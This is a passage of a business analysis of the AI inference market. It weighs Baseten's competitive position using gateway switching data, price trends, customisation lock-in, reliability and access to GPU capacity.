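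The data supports the first part of this for shared models. The number of inference providers on OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 during the year, and several often compete to serve the same model. On Vercel's gateway, developers can change models by editing one line of code. In July, three in four of the larger teams there moved at least a tenth of their tokens to different models, and three in five moved at least a quarter. Four-fifths of the tokens ran on models that hadn't been on the gateway six months earlier.

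The evidence on prices is mixed. The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell 13.6 percent in July, and *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports a further 23.2 percent drop in August. But Vercel calculates that July's average would have stayed almost flat if customers had kept using the same mix of models as in June, so that month's drop came mostly from customers moving to cheaper models rather than from sellers cutting prices. Such moves help Baseten when customers switch from Claude to GLM, and hurt it only when they switch from GLM to something cheaper.

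Over a longer period, prices for a given level of ability have fallen steeply. Mozilla finds that the lowest price for a model as good as the original GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or about threefold a year. A company that sold only that level of quality would have to triple its volume each year to keep its revenue steady. Baseten has grown much faster than that so far, partly because its customers keep moving to better models.

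A buyer can find out whether providers differ by testing the same model on each. A thousand requests like the programmer's to GLM-5.3 cost only $5 at Baseten's list price, and the buyer can send the same thousand to each rival, at busy and quiet hours. The important measurements are the wait before the first token, the speed after that, the number of failures and the total bill. The buyer also has to check the answers, because heavier quantization can make them worse. Vercel lists a speed for GLM-5.3 on Baseten but not on any competitor, so the figure doesn't show that Baseten is better.

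Baseten's defenders answer that shared models are a minor part of its business, since most of its tokens run on dedicated deployments of models that customers have customized. Edwards and Tolo, two of its investors, predict in *Blackbird invests in Baseten Series E* that choosing an inference provider will be among the "stickiest decisions of the next decade". Gateway data can't show whether they are right, since it mostly covers customers who call standard models. Demand for customized models is real, though. Fireworks said its volume of them had more than doubled since the summer.

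That figure also exposes a weakness in the reply, because Fireworks sells the same service. An adapted model ties its owner to a particular set of weights, but those are a file that another provider can run. The investors' central claim is that companies want to own and control their models, and the more control they have, the easier it should be to take those models elsewhere. For a large customer, moving might still take a few engineers several weeks, with work such as tuning the model on new machines, testing it and switching over without an interruption. That is enough to discourage a move to save 5 percent, but perhaps not to save 30 percent.

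Reliability could give customers a stronger reason to stay. A company whose product stops whenever its model does will pay extra to avoid failures, and running on 18 clouds should help Baseten prevent them. But its public record of incidents in November is ordinary at best, and it hasn't published failure rates to compare with those of Fireworks or Amazon.

Access to scarce computing capacity is currently the best-supported of Baseten's possible advantages. While GPUs are hard to rent, a customer who needs a thousand of them next week may care more about availability than price. A company with $3 billion can reserve capacity that smaller rivals can't. This advantage would weaken as soon as supply caught up with demand, and any long contracts Baseten had signed for GPUs would then become a burden.
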